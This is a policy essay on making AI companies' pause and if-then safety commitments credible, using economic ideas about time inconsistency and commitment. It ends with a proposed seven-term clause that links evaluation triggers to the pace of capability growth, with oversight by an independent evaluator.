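Every rule for changing a commitment also makes that commitment easier to escape. *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, describes the underlying problem. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best today but will no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. In one of the paper's examples, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build flood defences. But people expect that once enough houses stand there, the government will want to protect them, so they build anyway and the government builds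 the defences.

A company's promise to pause has the same weakness. Pausing looks sensible when it is years away, but at the threshold the company has a valuable model, rivals close behind and investors waiting. It will keep the promise only if breaking it would do the company more harm than pausing. Pausing does more harm when progress is faster, because a three-month pause gives up 0.4 of a doubling if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and 0.7 if it doubles every 131 days. The penalty for breaking the promise therefore has to grow as progress speeds up, or the company will have more reason to break it.

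Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow fixed rules, but a revised trend can break a fixed rule. Other economists doubted that the choice between rules and discretion was so stark. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, argued that central bankers had brought inflation down in the 1980s without binding rules, because they cared about the long run and resisted the temptation to inflate. Reputation may also hold an AI company to its commitments, but unlike a central bank, the company could lose customers to competitors by keeping its word.

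Susanne Lohmann's 1992 paper *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* offers a more useful compromise. In its model, an independent central bank sets policy, and the government can overrule it by accepting a fixed loss. In ordinary times the loss is large enough to deter the government, so the commitment holds. In a severe crisis, overruling the bank would be worth the loss, so the bank adjusts its policy in anticipation. An AI company could similarly make a commitment harder to loosen by requiring published reasons and a delay, and by having someone else hold a sum of money that the company forfeits if it acts without consent.

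Much of AI safety policy already rests on conditional promises. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, describes commitments in which a company promises that if a model has a given dangerous capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, certain safeguards will be in place, and the company will delay development or release if it needs to. People who disagree about how soon a model will have that capability can still agree on what to do if one does, and a company pays for the heavy safeguards only if it needs them. If-then commitments are well suited to an uncertain trend because they depend on what the model can do and not on the date.

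Critics fault both the "if" and the "then" of these commitments. Siméon Campos of the French non-profit SaferAI argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the thresholds were too vague, and that companies never said how likely or how severe a harm they would accept. A vague "if" lets a company decide for itself whether the condition has been met. A company can just as easily weaken the "then", as Anthropic did when it dropped its unconditional promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky's version also depends on preparing early, since a company that looks for safeguards only after finding the dangerous capability has to stop until they are ready, when stopping hurts it most.

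Unlike these critics, Anthropic concluded after a year under its first policy that it needed more flexibility. Its current policy treats many of its plans as public goals that it will openly grade itself on, not as hard commitments. The company says such goals can still force it to get work done. They are reasonable for research projects, whose results nobody can promise, but a poor fit for reviews, scoring and notice periods, which a company can always carry out if it chooses to. A commitment can therefore require the review and the evaluator's calculation while letting the trigger change with each calculation.

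### A model clause

These terms, with example numbers, could go into a company's safety policy, a contract with customers or an agreement among developers:

1. The company scores every new model on the agreed index, using its own strongest setup, before staff use the model for research. This includes models it doesn't plan to release.
2. The company starts a review when its best score has risen 4 points since the last review, or after 90 days, whichever comes first. It finishes within 30 days and puts no stronger model into use until then.
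3. At each review, an independent evaluator sets the trigger at the danger level minus the pace multiplied by the lead time. The pace is the higher of the averages over the last six and 12 months.
4. When its best score reaches the trigger, the company starts putting the safeguards in place. It uses no model above the danger level until the evaluator confirms that they work.
5. The evaluator can lower the danger level or shorten a deadline with immediate effect. The change lapses after 180 days unless an independent committee confirms it.
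6. Loosening any term needs the consent of the evaluator and the committee, published reasons and 90 days' notice. The danger level can rise by at most 4 points at a time.
7. If the index fails or changes, the evaluator rescores the last reviewed model on a replacement. Until then, reviews fall due every 45 days.

The danger level is the least certain number in the clause. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. If the index rises 29 points a year, setting the danger level five points too high means starting about two months late. A general index can also rise slowly while one dangerous skill improves quickly, so biology and hacking need their own tests and triggers.

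The formula assumes a steady pace between the trigger and the danger level. If the pace started at 29 points a year and doubled every year, models would gain 17 points in a six-month lead time, compared with the 14.5 the formula allows for. Over 18 months they would gain 77 points, compared with 44. The clause is reasonably safe for short lead times but unreliable for long ones, which is another reason to do the slow work in advance.

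A company also has a reason to understate the lead time, since a shorter estimate moves the trigger later. The evaluator can check the estimate against how long similar projects took. A company could evade the 30-day hold by calling a new model a minor update of the old one. Because of this risk, the first term covers every new model, but someone still has to decide what counts as new, and the evaluator will need enough access to see the training runs.

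The clause also can't bind a rival that hasn't signed it. A company that signs alone falls further behind its rivals at every hold, and the further it falls behind, the more it gains by leaving. Seven terms can make leaving slow, public and expensive, but unless the leading developers sign together, leaving may still be worthwhile if a rival moves fast enough.
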